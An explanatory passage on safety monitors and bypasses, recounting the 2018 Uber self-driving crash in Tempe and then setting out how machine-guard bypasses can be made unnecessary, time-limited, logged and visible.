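On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's self-driving system added. Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two reasons for switching off Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's software drove the car. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. There was also no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands to the brakes. Both problems were real, but switching off Volvo's system left the car without an independent monitor when experimental software was driving, although it had one when a person drove.

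Uber's software had a weaker check of its own. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The system then held back the brakes for one second. Uber's engineers had programmed this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It gave the system time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not warn the operator that the delay had begun. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. By then, the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, and in such cases the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per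 hour.

The remaining protection was the operator, who was supposed to watch the road. She had been looking down at a television show streaming on her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

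Volvo later simulated the accident with its emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors, so the real brake might have done somewhat worse. But the actual impact was at 39 miles per hour, so the brake would very probably still have helped.

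After the accident, Uber and Volvo took a matter of months to solve the engineering conflict that had justified switching off the monitor. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking command takes priority. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were by then limited to 25 miles per hour.

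### Making a bypass unnecessary, short and visible

The best remedy is to remove the reason for the bypass. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes many defeated guards to machines that workers have no safe way to set up, adjust or check for faults. A designer can provide a safe way, for example a mode that lets the machine move with the door open, but only slowly and while the operator holds down a button. The cart could have a similar mode for technicians who need to watch it steer from close by.

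In the DGUV survey, 53.5 per cent of respondents favoured making guards harder to defeat, but if such a guard still prevents necessary work, people may only find a cruder way round it. More respondents, 72.4 per cent, favoured intelligent guards, such as cameras that can distinguish a person from a machine, which would cause fewer unnecessary stops. These guards are more complex, however, and harder to verify.

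Some bypasses will remain necessary, so the designer should provide an official one that expires automatically. Suppose a technician bypasses the cart's monitor for half an hour once a month, and once a year forgets to restore it until the next month's visit. The monitor is then disabled for about 736 hours a year, or 8.4 per cent of the time, nearly all of it because of that one lapse. If every bypass expires after two hours, the total cannot exceed 24 hours a year, or 0.27 per cent.

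When a bypass expires, the system should return control to the monitor, not just sound a reminder. A warning a few minutes beforehand would let the technician finish safely. The system should also record who started each bypass and for what task. If the log shows that people bypass the monitor every Monday for the same job, the machine probably needs a better way to do that job.

Attackers can also use an official bypass. If a manager can switch off the cart's monitor from an office computer, so can anyone who breaks into that computer, much as the intruder at the Saudi plant worked from an engineering workstation. A key switch on the cart is less convenient, but somebody has to be there to turn it.

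Everyone nearby should be able to see that the monitor is disabled. DGUV considers permanent bypasses especially dangerous because they endanger people who do not know about them. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with an emergency exit that has an alarm. The exit is also a good model for a bypass, because anyone inside can open it but doing so sounds the alarm.

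A green lamp would be enough for the cart if it were wired like a permission signal, so that it goes dark when the monitor is bypassed or broken.
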